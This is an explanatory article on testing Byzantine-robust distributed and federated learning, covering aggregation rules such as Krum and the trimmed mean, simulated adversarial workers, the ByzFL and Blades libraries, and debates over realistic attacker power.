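# Testing robust distributed learning with simulated adversarial workers

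## Distributed training and the problem of misbehaving workers

In distributed learning, many machines train one machine-learning model together. Each machine, or worker, uses its own data to compute an update, which is a proposed change to the model, and sends it to a server. The server combines the updates, changes the model and repeats the process. Robust distributed learning deals with workers that send wrong updates, either because of a fault or because an attacker controls them. Researchers design ways of combining updates that limit the damage. They test these methods in simulation by replacing a few workers with programs that misbehave on purpose, training the model as usual, and measuring how well it performs.

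Operators of such systems vary widely in how much they know about the workers. In a datacenter, one company usually owns all the workers. In federated learning, the workers belong to the people or organisations that own the data, who share only what they have computed from it, not the raw data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, put a typical federation of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, at 2 to 100 members. A federation of phones may have as many as ten billion devices, and 5% or more of those taking part in a round fail or drop out.

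Some recent projects let anyone join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links. Participants needed no approval and came and went freely. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. An operator who has never met the workers has little reason to assume they are all honest.

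### One round of training

Most of these systems build on stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD treats a model as a long list of numbers $w$, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the data with those parameters. The gradient of the loss is a vector of the same length as $w$ that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction improves the model slightly. The method is called stochastic because it estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data.

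To spread the work over $n$ workers, the server runs training in rounds. In round $t$ it broadcasts the current parameters $w_t$. Each worker $i$ computes a gradient estimate $v_i$ from its own data and sends it back. The server then applies an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns the $n$ vectors into one, and takes a step of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,F(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

$F$ is usually the plain average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the scheme in this form. If a worker sends no vector, the server treats the missing vector as zero.

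McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that introduced the term federated learning, call the scheme FedSGD when every selected worker computes the gradient over all of its own data and the server weights each gradient by the number of examples behind it. The drawback is the cost of communication, since a phone on a slow link has to send a vector as large as the model for every single step. Their alternative, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, has each worker take several steps on its own before it sends anything. Starting from $w_t$, worker $i$ arrives at its own parameters $w_i$, and the server averages these to get the next model. With exactly one full-data step per worker the two schemes coincide, because (leaving the weights aside)

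$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_t-\eta v_i\right) \;=\; w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i .$$

When workers take several local steps between communications with the server, each worker computes gradients from the second step on at a point that no other worker has visited. A worker with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps before reporting to the server. With this approach, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised SGD. Lidin and colleagues also used local steps. Their participants took 30 per round and then sent a compressed version of the change in their parameters.

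An "update" is whatever a worker sends to the server: a gradient, a change in parameters, or a momentum vector, which is a running average of the worker's recent gradients. The server receives only the finished vector, not the computation that produced it. Repeating the computation to check the vector would remove most of the benefit of distributing the work, and in federated learning the server does not have the data to do so.

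### How one worker controls an average

Suppose that workers $1$ to $n-1$ are honest and that an attacker controls worker $n$. The attacker picks any vector $U$ and wants the average to equal it. It is enough to send

$$v_n = nU-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}v_i .$$

When the server adds up all $n$ updates, the honest ones cancel and $nU$ remains, so the average is $U$, the vector the attacker chose. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the attacker can do the same to any linear combination with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$ by sending $v_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i v_i\right)$. Therefore, neither weighting workers by how much data they hold nor recruiting more honest workers prevents the attack. With more honest workers, the attacker only has to send a longer vector.

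Suppose a model has a single parameter and four honest workers send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which sum to 4.4 and average 1.1. An attacker who controls a fifth worker can make the average −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 4.4 = −54.4. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, about nine times as far as the honest updates alone would have moved it.

In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out that averaging a few randomly chosen updates fails if the attacker knows which random numbers the server will draw, and they assume the attacker does. Limiting the length of updates helps more. Lidin and colleagues rescaled each update relative to the median length, so that no abnormally large one could dominate, and ran a validator that scored participants partly by whether their updates lowered the loss on small batches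 of data. A limit on length stops the attacker from reaching an arbitrary $U$, but each adversarial worker can still send an update of the maximum allowed length in the wrong direction.

### Robust aggregation rules

The other remedy is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, an $F$ designed to limit the influence of up to $f$ adversarial workers among the $n$. The same few rules appear in nearly every experiment.

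Entry $k$ of the coordinate-wise median is the median of the $n$ numbers that the workers sent for that entry. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each entry and averages the remaining $n-2f$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In the example, the server receives −54.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, in increasing order. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $f=1$ drops −54.4 and 1.5, which gives (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, or about 0.97. Both are close to the honest average of 1.1. Neither would change if the attacker sent −5,000,000 or 0.7 instead of −54.4, because any value below 0.8 has the same effect.

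The geometric median takes the vectors whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-v_i\rVert .$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances. Chen and colleagues note that if the distances are squared, the minimiser is the plain average, with the same weakness as before. For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server divides the workers into groups, averages the updates within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages rather than of the individual updates.

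Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, outputs one of the updates it receives. The natural way to choose one would be to take the update closest to all the others, by the sum of squared distances. Two colluding workers can defeat that. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates away with it. The other sends a vector at that displaced average, which is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, and so wins. Krum leaves the remote vectors out of the reckoning. Each update gets the score

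$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $v_i$, and the output is the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires $n>2f+2$. In the example each score counts two neighbours. The update 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, which is the lowest, and Krum returns 1.0.

Krum may well select an adversarial update. If the attacker in the example had sent 0.88, Krum would have selected it, because its score of 0.021 is lower than the 0.024 for 1.0. The harm would have been slight. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues allows for this case. An adversarial update can win only if its score is no higher than any honest worker's, and from this they derive a limit on its distance from the true gradient that depends only on how far apart the honest updates are.

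Published definitions of these rules sometimes differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour in each score. On the original five numbers, it returns 1.1, while the 2017 version returns 1.0. A common extension, MultiKrum, averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. According to Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in experiments, but nobody had proved it robust until they did, nine years after the original Krum paper mentioned it.

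Robustness alone is not enough. Yin and colleagues observe that a server that always outputs zero is immune to every adversarial worker but learns nothing. The rules above all discard some information from honest workers along with the bad, and researchers judge them partly by how much honest information they lose. Every robust rule also needs $n>2f$, because if half the workers are adversarial, they can pose as a second honest group as large as the real one, and nothing in the updates shows which group is honest.

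### Why the adversarial worker may send anything

A worker that may do anything at all is usually called "Byzantine". The term goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which deals with computer systems whose broken parts send conflicting information to different places. The paper presents the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, which has to work even though the traitors "may do anything they wish".

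With unsigned messages, the Byzantine generals problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Training with a central server requires only an honest majority of workers. The generals need a larger majority because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, whereas a worker reports to a single server. Blanchard and colleagues, who applied the Byzantine model to SGD in 2017, assume that this server is reliable. In their model, up to $f$ of the $n$ workers may send arbitrary vectors, know the aggregation rule and every other worker's updates, and coordinate with one another.

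Assuming that a misbehaving worker can send any message is pessimistic, since most real faults are surely milder. The reason for assuming it is that faults vary widely. Yin and colleagues mention crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels. The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), adds software bugs and biases in local datasets. In federated learning, as Chen and colleagues stress, an outsider can reprogram data owners' devices and control them completely. If engineers guard only against a list of expected faults, an attacker who learns the list will do something that is not on it. A model that permits every message needs no such list. It also covers damage that is hard to spot, since Yin and colleagues found that adversarial updates of quite moderate size can noticeably degrade the result.

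### Proofs and simulated attacks

A proof of robustness covers every behaviour that its assumptions allow. The theorem on Krum holds whatever the $f$ adversarial workers send, including attacks that nobody has thought of, but it restricts the honest workers. Their gradients must be independent draws from one distribution, which rules out workers with different kinds of data, and the noise in those gradients must be small compared with the length of the true gradient. For $n=5$ and $f=1$, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the standard deviation of an honest gradient to stay below about 24% of that length. Larger samples reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum. A run that meets the condition at the start may well violate it later, and the theorem then no longer applies.

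A simulation can use a real neural network and real data, with whatever noise they bring, without assuming that the honest gradients are well behaved. But it covers only the misbehaviour that somebody programmed and ran. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for such experiments, which reports a "worst-case" accuracy for each aggregation rule. This is the lowest accuracy across the attacks that the user listed in a configuration file. Bareilles and colleagues use a much broader worst case. They measure a rule's error as a supremum over all possible sets of input vectors and all choices of which workers are honest, so any particular set of inputs gives only a lower bound on that error. A simulated attack likewise gives only a lower bound on the damage that misbehaving workers can do.

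An adversarial worker chooses a new vector in every round, and in a large model that vector has billions of entries. Simulations test only a few methods of choosing it, so they cover a small part of what such a worker could do. The strength of the evidence that a scheme would also withstand untested methods depends on who picked the tested ones, how much the simulated attacker knew, and how hard the testers tried to make the scheme fail.

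## How a simulated attack run works, step by step

In most of these experiments, one program on one computer simulates the server, the honest workers and the attacker. The package page for ByzFL, the library that González and colleagues built, has a short example that trains a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with three honest workers and one attacker.

### The training loop

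The program first divides a dataset among the honest workers. The example uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of digits. It divides the images unevenly, whereas a random split would make the workers' data identically distributed. For each digit, the program draws the workers' shares of the images from a Dirichlet distribution, so one worker may hold most of the 3s and hardly any 7s. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter α make the workers' data differ more, and the example sets α to 0.5. Some datasets come already divided. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a paper on another library for such experiments, used motion recordings from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone at the waist, and spread them over 30 workers.

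The attacker in the ByzFL example gets no data, since it does not compute a gradient. Once the honest workers have their data, the program repeats the same steps every round:

```
divide the training data among the n − f honest workers
w ← initial parameters
for t = 0, 1, …, T:
    every 100 rounds: measure the accuracy of w on the test data
    for each honest worker i:
        g ← gradient of the loss at w, on a batch of worker i's data
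        v_i ← β·v_i + (1 − β)·g                (momentum)
    b ← attack(v_1, …, v_{n−f})
    w ← w − η·F(v_1, …, v_{n−f}, b, …, b)      (f copies of b)
```

A simulated attack run is ordinary distributed training except for the line that calls the attack function. The function takes the honest updates as input and returns one vector. The program copies that vector $f$ times and passes the copies to the aggregation rule along with the honest updates. The experimenter only has to swap the function to try a different attack.

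The attacker in this loop is omniscient, because all the honest updates are in memory before the attack function runs. A real attacker would have to intercept them or guess. But copying the same vector to all $f$ adversarial workers makes the attacker weaker than the Byzantine model allows. The two colluding workers who can defeat the naive version of Krum send different vectors, so an experimenter would have to rewrite the copying step to simulate them. Attacks on the training data also need a different method. ByzFL's code for ordinary workers has a switch that simulates a worker with wrongly labelled images.

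The example prints the model's accuracy on images that no worker trained on. Accuracy starts at 6%, reaches 93% after 300 rounds, drops to 86% by round 400, peaks at 97.8% in round 900 and ends at 97.3%. Because accuracy swings this much, a single reading can be off by several points. Interpreting the final figure also requires two comparisons. The same run without an attacker would show how much accuracy the attack removed, and the same run with plain averaging would show whether the attack does any harm when there is no defense. Without the second comparison, a high accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak.

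### One aggregation by hand

ByzFL's documentation also has a smaller example with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose mean is (4, 5, 6). One attacker uses sign flipping, which here means sending the negated mean, (−4, −5, −6).

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Adversarial update | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Honest mean | 4 | 5 | 6 |
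| Trimmed mean of all four | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Plain average of all four | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the first entry, the trimmed mean with $f=1$ drops −4 and 7 and averages the remaining values to get (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The attacker still has some influence, because trimming its low value also removes an honest value at the top. The result lies about 2.6 from the honest mean, compared with 4.4 for the plain average.

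The plain average is further off, but it is exactly half the honest mean, so it points in the right direction. This holds for any minority of attackers. If the honest mean is $m$ and each of the $f$ adversarial workers sends $-m$, the average is

$$\frac{(n-f)\,m-f\,m}{n}=\left(1-\frac{2f}{n}\right)m .$$

The server takes a shorter step in the right direction, which a larger learning rate would make up for. An experimenter who used only this attack might conclude that plain averaging is fairly robust.

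A longer attack vector does more damage. If the attackers send $-\tau m$, the average is $\frac{n-f-f\tau}{n}\,m$, which is zero when $\tau=(n-f)/f$ and points in the opposite direction to $m$ for any larger $\tau$. With three honest workers and one attacker, the average is zero at $\tau=3$. The ByzFL documentation page *Byzantine Client* applies this attack with $\tau=3$ to the same three vectors and gets (−12, −15, −18), which exactly cancels the sum of the honest updates. The digit-recognition example uses the same attack, $\tau$ and numbers of workers, so with plain averaging its model would have learned nothing. In the small example, the trimmed mean stays at (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

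### Settings to fix before the run

The outcome of a run depends on many choices the experimenter makes in advance. The table shows these choices for the digit-recognition example and for a sample configuration file from González and colleagues' paper.

| Setting | Digit-recognition example | Sample configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Honest workers, $n-f$ | 3 | 10 |
| Adversarial workers, $f$ | 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
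| Attack | $-3$ times the honest mean | Sign flipping; A Little Is Enough |
| Aggregation rule | Trimmed mean | Median; trimmed mean |
| Data split | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | Similarity 1, 0.66 and 0.33 |
| Model | Small convolutional network | The same |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1, halved at rounds 200 and 400 |
| Momentum, β | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 800 |
| Random seeds | 1 | 3 |

Both set-ups also shorten any update longer than 2 before they aggregate, and the example then mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. The sample configuration lists four values of $f$, three data splits, two rules, two attacks and three seeds, and ByzFL runs every combination, for a total of 144 training runs. The seed determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the batches. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, and using several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

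Raising $f$ can also change the total number of workers or the amount of data the honest workers hold. In the sample configuration, the number of honest workers stays at ten, so $n$ grows from 11 to 14. Li and colleagues instead kept $n$ at 60 for two of their three datasets and made up to 40% of the workers malicious. They had divided the data among all 60 workers, so at 40% the honest workers hold 60% of it. Some of the accuracy lost at high $f$ may therefore come from missing data and not from the attack.

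The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the same workers adversarial throughout, as in the digit-recognition example, or draw new attackers every round. The choice makes little difference to a rule that treats each round separately, provided that the workers send plain gradients and hold similar data. It matters more if the server keeps a record of each worker's past updates. If the server picks a random subset of workers each round, as federated systems often do, some rounds may include too many attackers. For example, if 24 of 60 workers are adversarial and the server picks ten, at least half of the ten will be adversarial in about 36% of rounds, and no robust rule can handle those rounds. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having every worker take part in every round.

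### What a single machine leaves out

In the loop above, every update arrives complete and on time. On a real network, messages arrive late or never, machines crash, and a server that waits for all $n$ workers may wait forever. In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) present a library for robust training on separate machines, which they ran on Grid5000, a research testbed of computer clusters. They note that the standard group-communication calls in the machine-learning framework PyTorch block indefinitely if one process crashes.

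Garfield's server can instead go ahead with the fastest replies. If up to $f$ workers may stay silent, it can count on only $n-f$ replies, so it waits for that many. But the missing workers may be honest and slow, in which case all $f$ attackers are among those that replied. With 18 workers, 3 of them adversarial, the server waits for 15, and the attackers' share can rise from 17% to 20%. An attacker that has no gradient to compute can easily be among the fastest. In a single-machine simulation that delivers every update, reply speed doesn't affect which updates the server receives.

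Delays also degrade training by themselves, because the server combines outdated updates. When Guerraoui and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, the robust versions were up to 10% less accurate than ordinary PyTorch. The largest loss in accuracy came from combining such delays with a network that had no central server. They also describe an attack on TensorFlow, another framework, that no choice of vector can represent. In TensorFlow's standard distributed mode, all machines share one graph of computations, and an adversarial machine can use it to run code on the honest ones.

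Guerraoui and colleagues then made some of the real machines adversarial. They trained CifarNet, a smaller image classifier, with 11 workers and 3 copies of the server, including one adversarial worker and one adversarial server. The adversarial machines sent random vectors in one experiment and their true vectors multiplied by −100 in the other. Ordinary PyTorch and a version that tolerates only crashes both failed to learn under either attack. Garfield's robust version, which replicates the server, reached normal accuracy within the experiment's 20 passes through the data.

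Plain averaging was bound to fail under the second attack, because the one reversed vector was about a hundred times as long as each of the ten honest ones and outweighed them combined. A robust rule can also easily exclude a vector that long. Guerraoui and colleagues call these runs a "sanity check" of their implementation, and they are good evidence that the software works when real machines exchange the vectors, but weak evidence about subtler attacks. The paper gives $3f+1$ as the number of servers needed to tolerate $f$ adversarial ones, which makes four for $f=1$. These runs had three, so either the condition is stricter than necessary or the attacks were too weak to show why a fourth server is needed.

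A single machine is usually enough to compare aggregation rules, since a rule that receives the same vectors gives the same output wherever the workers computed them. It is also much cheaper than a real deployment, which matters when an experiment consists of 144 runs. A real deployment is needed to study timing, crashes, communication overhead or the security of the software.

### ByzFL and Blades

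ByzFL's code follows the loop closely, with separate components for the honest worker, the attacker, the server and the division of the data. Its attacks and aggregation rules work on plain arrays of numbers, so a researcher can try a rule on three short vectors without training anything. Two of the attacks search for the strength that does the most damage against the aggregation rule in use. For larger experiments, the user writes one configuration file, and the library runs the combinations of settings and plots the results.

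Li and colleagues designed Blades for larger numbers of workers. It runs on Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many processors or machines. One Ray process can run several simulated workers in turn, so the number of workers does not depend on the hardware. On the same hardware, a round took 1.4 seconds with 16 workers and 34.5 seconds with 512. Using more machines speeds up the simulation, but the simulation still does not test network faults, because each round waits for every worker.

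To add an attack to Blades, the user writes a function that the library calls at a set point in the round. Label flipping, for example, runs before each batch and replaces label $i$ with $9-i$. An attack that depends on the honest updates runs in the central program after all the workers have finished, and can read those updates but not change them. Li and colleagues considered letting the simulated attackers exchange messages, as real colluders would, but decided against it because the attackers could wait for one another forever. Both libraries therefore simulate collusion with one function that has access to all the honest updates.

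Attacks in Blades are used within a training run, while those in ByzFL also work without one. This difference is clearer than the one González and colleagues draw when they write that Blades "is not designed to be extended or built upon". Their claim seems to conflict with Blades' interface for new attacks, and Li and colleagues name extensibility as one of their design goals.

Both libraries are still available, but there is little sign of recent work on either. As of spring 2026, the latest ByzFL release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was version 0.0.11, dated 22 July 2025. In March 2026, the Center for Digital Trust at EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works, listed its support for the library as inactive. Blades had last changed in February 2025, according to an April 2025 check by ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. Its repository lists six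 built-in attacks, the newest from a 2021 paper, so anyone testing a scheme against later attacks has to program them first. ByzPy, a newer package with a similar purpose, reached version 0.1.4 in January 2026, according to PyPI.

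## Which misbehaviours are plausible, and how much power the attacker is given

The attack function in the training loop may return any vector, so the experimenter has to choose which ones to try. According to *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), real workers may fail to respond, send an update corrupted by a fault, or send one crafted to bias the result. The simplest simulated attacks imitate these events, and one more imitates a worker with bad data.

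### Simple behaviours and their formulas

In the table, $v_i$ is the update that worker $i$ would have sent if it were honest.

| Behaviour | Real event | What the adversarial worker sends |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Crash | $0$, if the server fills in a zero vector |
| Constant value | Stuck process | $(c, c, \dots, c)$ |
| Gaussian noise | Corrupted memory or transmission | A random draw from $N(0, s^2 I)$ |
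| Sign flipping | Sabotage | $-\tau v_i$, with $\tau>0$ |
| Label flipping | Mislabelled or poisoned data | The gradient for label $9-l$ instead of $l$ |

None of these attacks requires information about the other workers. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on attacks this simple.

If $f$ of the $n$ workers send zeros, they can defeat Krum, the rule that outputs the update closest to its neighbours. Under plain averaging, they only multiply the step by $(n-f)/n$. Suppose honest updates scatter around the true gradient $g$ with a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2$. In a model with many parameters, the random errors of two workers are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2\sigma^2$. The squared distance from an honest update to the zero vector is about $\sigma^2+\lVert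 g\rVert^2$. Once $\lVert g\rVert$ falls below $\sigma$, the zero vector is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it and the model stops moving. This can happen late in training, when the noise condition in the theorem on Krum no longer holds.

Gaussian noise is easier to defend against. A noise vector with $d$ entries of standard deviation $s$ has a length of about $s\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for a million parameters and $s=1$, so a rule that compares distances can usually exclude it. Even plain averaging is somewhat protected, because the noise has no consistent direction and partly cancels over many rounds. If the $f$ adversarial workers draw their noise independently, the noise in the average over all $n$ workers has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt f/n$ per entry. If the program instead draws one vector and copies it $f$ times, as ByzFL's loop does,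 the standard deviation is $sf/n$, which is twice as large for $f=4$. Real corruption may look different from Gaussian noise, since a single flipped bit can make one entry enormous and leave the rest intact.

Some programs implement sign flipping by negating the mean of the honest updates, as in the worked example above, and others by negating the worker's own gradient. The two have nearly the same effect on the average when the data is identically distributed across workers. When the data is heterogeneous, a worker that negates its own gradient mainly makes the model worse on data like its own.

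Label flipping is different because the worker follows the protocol exactly, computing a correct gradient from wrong labels. On ten-class data, the rule $l \to 9-l$ swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. For $C$ classes the rule is $l \to C-1-l$, which leaves the middle class unchanged if $C$ is odd.

How far this moves the gradient depends on the stage of training. A digit classifier computes ten scores and turns them into a vector of probabilities $p$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is

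$$p-e_l ,$$

where $e_l$ has a 1 in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. At the start every probability is about 0.1. The flipped gradient $p-e_{9-l}$ then has the same length as the honest one, and the cosine of the angle between them is −1/9, so it is nearly perpendicular to the honest gradient and far from a reversal. When the model has learned to classify the image confidently, the honest gradient is close to zero while the flipped one has a length of about 1.4. Flipped labels therefore produce conspicuously long updates late in training.

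More flipped data also makes the update longer. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) used this in *Back to the Drawing Board* to build a stronger attack, which adds as much mislabelled data as the aggregation rule will let through. They also found that limiting how much data any one worker may contribute is a simple remedy.

### How many workers the attacker controls

Besides the behaviour itself, the experimenter chooses what share of the workers the attacker controls, how much it knows about the honest updates, whether the adversarial workers collude, and whether the attacker can alter their messages or only their data.

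The share of workers that the attacker controls has caused the most disagreement. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that leading papers on attacks assume up to 25%, and papers on defences up to 50%. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At their estimate of about $25 per device, that many would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' operating systems, escape anti-malware checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app as it changes. People who could do all this would probably earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the company might reach a large share for less money, but would probably also control the server, which robust aggregation assumes is honest.

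They therefore regard 0.01% as a practical upper limit for an attacker who alters messages and 0.1% for one who only poisons data. At these shares, they measured the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of workers | Altered messages, 0.01% of workers |
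|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With robust rules, even 1% of adversarial workers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice, but the results in the last column hardly support this. They describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, and on FEMNIST one adversarial worker in 10,000 caused a larger fall.

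These losses are small, given that a single worker can dictate the output of plain averaging. Sampling explains much of the difference. A server that picks 50 workers per round from a population with 0.01% attackers selects an attacker in about one round in 200, and the model can recover between those rounds. However, an attacker can still overwrite the model in any round for which it is selected.

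Khan and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, repeated the argument on a larger scale. They trained a language model on posts from the website Stack Overflow, treating each of its roughly 300,000 users as a worker, so the customary 20% means 60,000 compromised devices. At that share, an attack called Stat-Opt, which pushes every parameter against the honest direction, did serious damage to plain averaging, but at small shares it did none. They are inconsistent about where the harm begins. In one place they write that plain averaging is unaffected below 5%, and in another that the attack has zero impact below 2%. The lower figure is safer to quote, and even that corresponds to 6,000 devices.

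Sampling cannot explain this result. The server picked 50 workers per round, so with 2% attackers, about 64% of rounds included at least one, and in each of those rounds a single long enough vector could have replaced the average. Plain averaging survived because Stat-Opt did not send such a vector. The experiment tested only this attack, so it shows that Stat-Opt needs many workers to harm an average, not that averaging is safe when 1% of workers are attackers. Khan and colleagues note that averaging suffered some damage at 0.01% in the earlier experiments on the other three datasets.

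The argument about cost also applies mainly to federations of phones. In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised member is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept this and rely on such members' contracts and professional IT staff. They also found that poisoned data had no effect in small federations, even with plain averaging. Open training runs have neither contracts nor huge numbers of participants. A determined attacker could plausibly rent 66 machines, which would make up 20% of the 330 contributed to the 40-day run described earlier. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already stopped people from registering fake participants, but this is in doubt when anyone may join.

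### What the attacker can see

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an omniscient attacker impractical and give theirs only the data on the devices it controls. This limits the attacker less than it seems to, because an attacker with $f$ workers can estimate the true gradient by averaging $f$ honest updates. If the data are identically distributed, the squared error of this estimate is $\sigma^2/f$, so with ten workers it is about three times as accurate as a single honest update. If the data are heterogeneous, the attacker's workers may be unrepresentative and its estimate far from the true gradient.

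The server also gives information away. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, describe an attacker that sees only the models the server broadcasts. Let $v_i^{t}$ be the update of worker $i$ in round $t$, and let worker $s$ be the attacker. If the server averages, the change in the model reveals what all the others sent:

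$$\sum_{i\neq s} v_i^{t-1}=\frac{n\,(w_{t-1}-w_t)}{\eta}-v_s^{t-1}.$$

The attacker assumes that the other workers will send nearly the same updates as in the last round, and chooses its own so that the sum moves the model to its target. This is the attack on the average described at the beginning, with last round's updates in place of the current ones. The attacker has to take part in consecutive rounds, which hospitals always do but phones rarely do. In an experiment on MNIST digits, one such attacker, training alongside ten honest users with 6,000 images each, made the shared model label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on.

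Some researchers deliberately give the simulated attacker more knowledge than a real one could have. Giskard, a system built by Touat and colleagues, computes a median with cryptographic methods that hide the workers' updates from one another, so a real attacker inside it could not see the honest updates. They still tested the median against two omniscient attacks, both tuned to do the most damage, as "conservative stress tests". With 25 adversarial workers out of 100, accuracy on MNIST under the more damaging attack was 97% when the workers' data were almost identically distributed and 93% at moderate heterogeneity (Dirichlet parameter α = 0.5). It fell to 18% at α = 0.1, where about half the workers had at least three quarters of their images from a single class. A test with a weaker attacker might have missed this failure.

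This is a good reason to give the simulated attacker unrealistic knowledge, but passing such a test is stronger evidence about real attackers than failing it. If a rule withstands an attacker that sees everything, one that sees less is unlikely to do better with the same kind of vector, though it might with a different kind. A real attacker might be unable to find the damaging vector even when the rule fails the test, as it did at α = 0.1.

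Experiments with unrealistically large shares of attackers need a separate justification. Touat and colleagues require fewer than a quarter of the participants to be adversarial, so a run with 25 attackers out of 100 participants tests the scheme at its stated limit. The accuracy measured in such a run does not predict the accuracy when only 0.1% of participants are attackers.

### Attackers that do not communicate

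Most simulated attackers collude, since one function chooses the vector for all of them. On real devices, this would require a command server or messages between the compromised machines in every round. Firewalls might detect this communication, and the coordination would fail whenever devices dropped out. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this makes colluding attacks impractical, and ask how much damage attackers can do without exchanging messages.

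In their attack, malware on each device first computes an honest update $v_i$ from the local data and then sends

$$v_i+\gamma_i\,\psi .$$

The vector $\psi$ is a direction chosen in advance, and the malware estimates the scale $\gamma_i$ from the sequence of models the server has broadcast. The scale should be large enough to do harm but small enough for the result to pass as an honest update. The malware knows neither the aggregation rule nor any other worker's update. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences, five of them robust aggregation rules, and did more damage than six existing attacks on six datasets. One type of defence did help, in which the server checks updates against trusted data of its own, but Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to keep data away from the server.

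Under this definition, attackers cannot share private information during the attack, but they can start with the same code and goal. They also all receive the same model from the server. Workers infected with the same malware can therefore push the model in the same direction without communicating. To simulate this, an experimenter has to call the attack function once for each adversarial worker and pass it only that worker's data and the past models, rather than all the honest updates.

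If the results hold up, attackers can defeat a robust rule without collusion or omniscience, which removes one objection to the attacks in the literature. The objection that it is difficult to compromise enough devices remains. Mouri and colleagues cite 20% as the share that a successful attack typically needs, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. Malware can spread without a command server, but somebody still has to get it onto those devices, give it deep enough access to change the updates, and keep it hidden.

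### Altering messages or only data

An attacker must take control of a device's software to alter its messages, but can poison its data by typing misleading text into a keyboard app or clicking on the wrong things. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore allow ten times as many workers with poisoned data as workers that send altered messages, but they expect each poisoned worker to do less harm. A poisoned worker still sends a true gradient of the loss, and many vectors are not the gradient for any data. For example, the derivative of $\max(x,y)$ with respect to $x$ is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the message can report 500.

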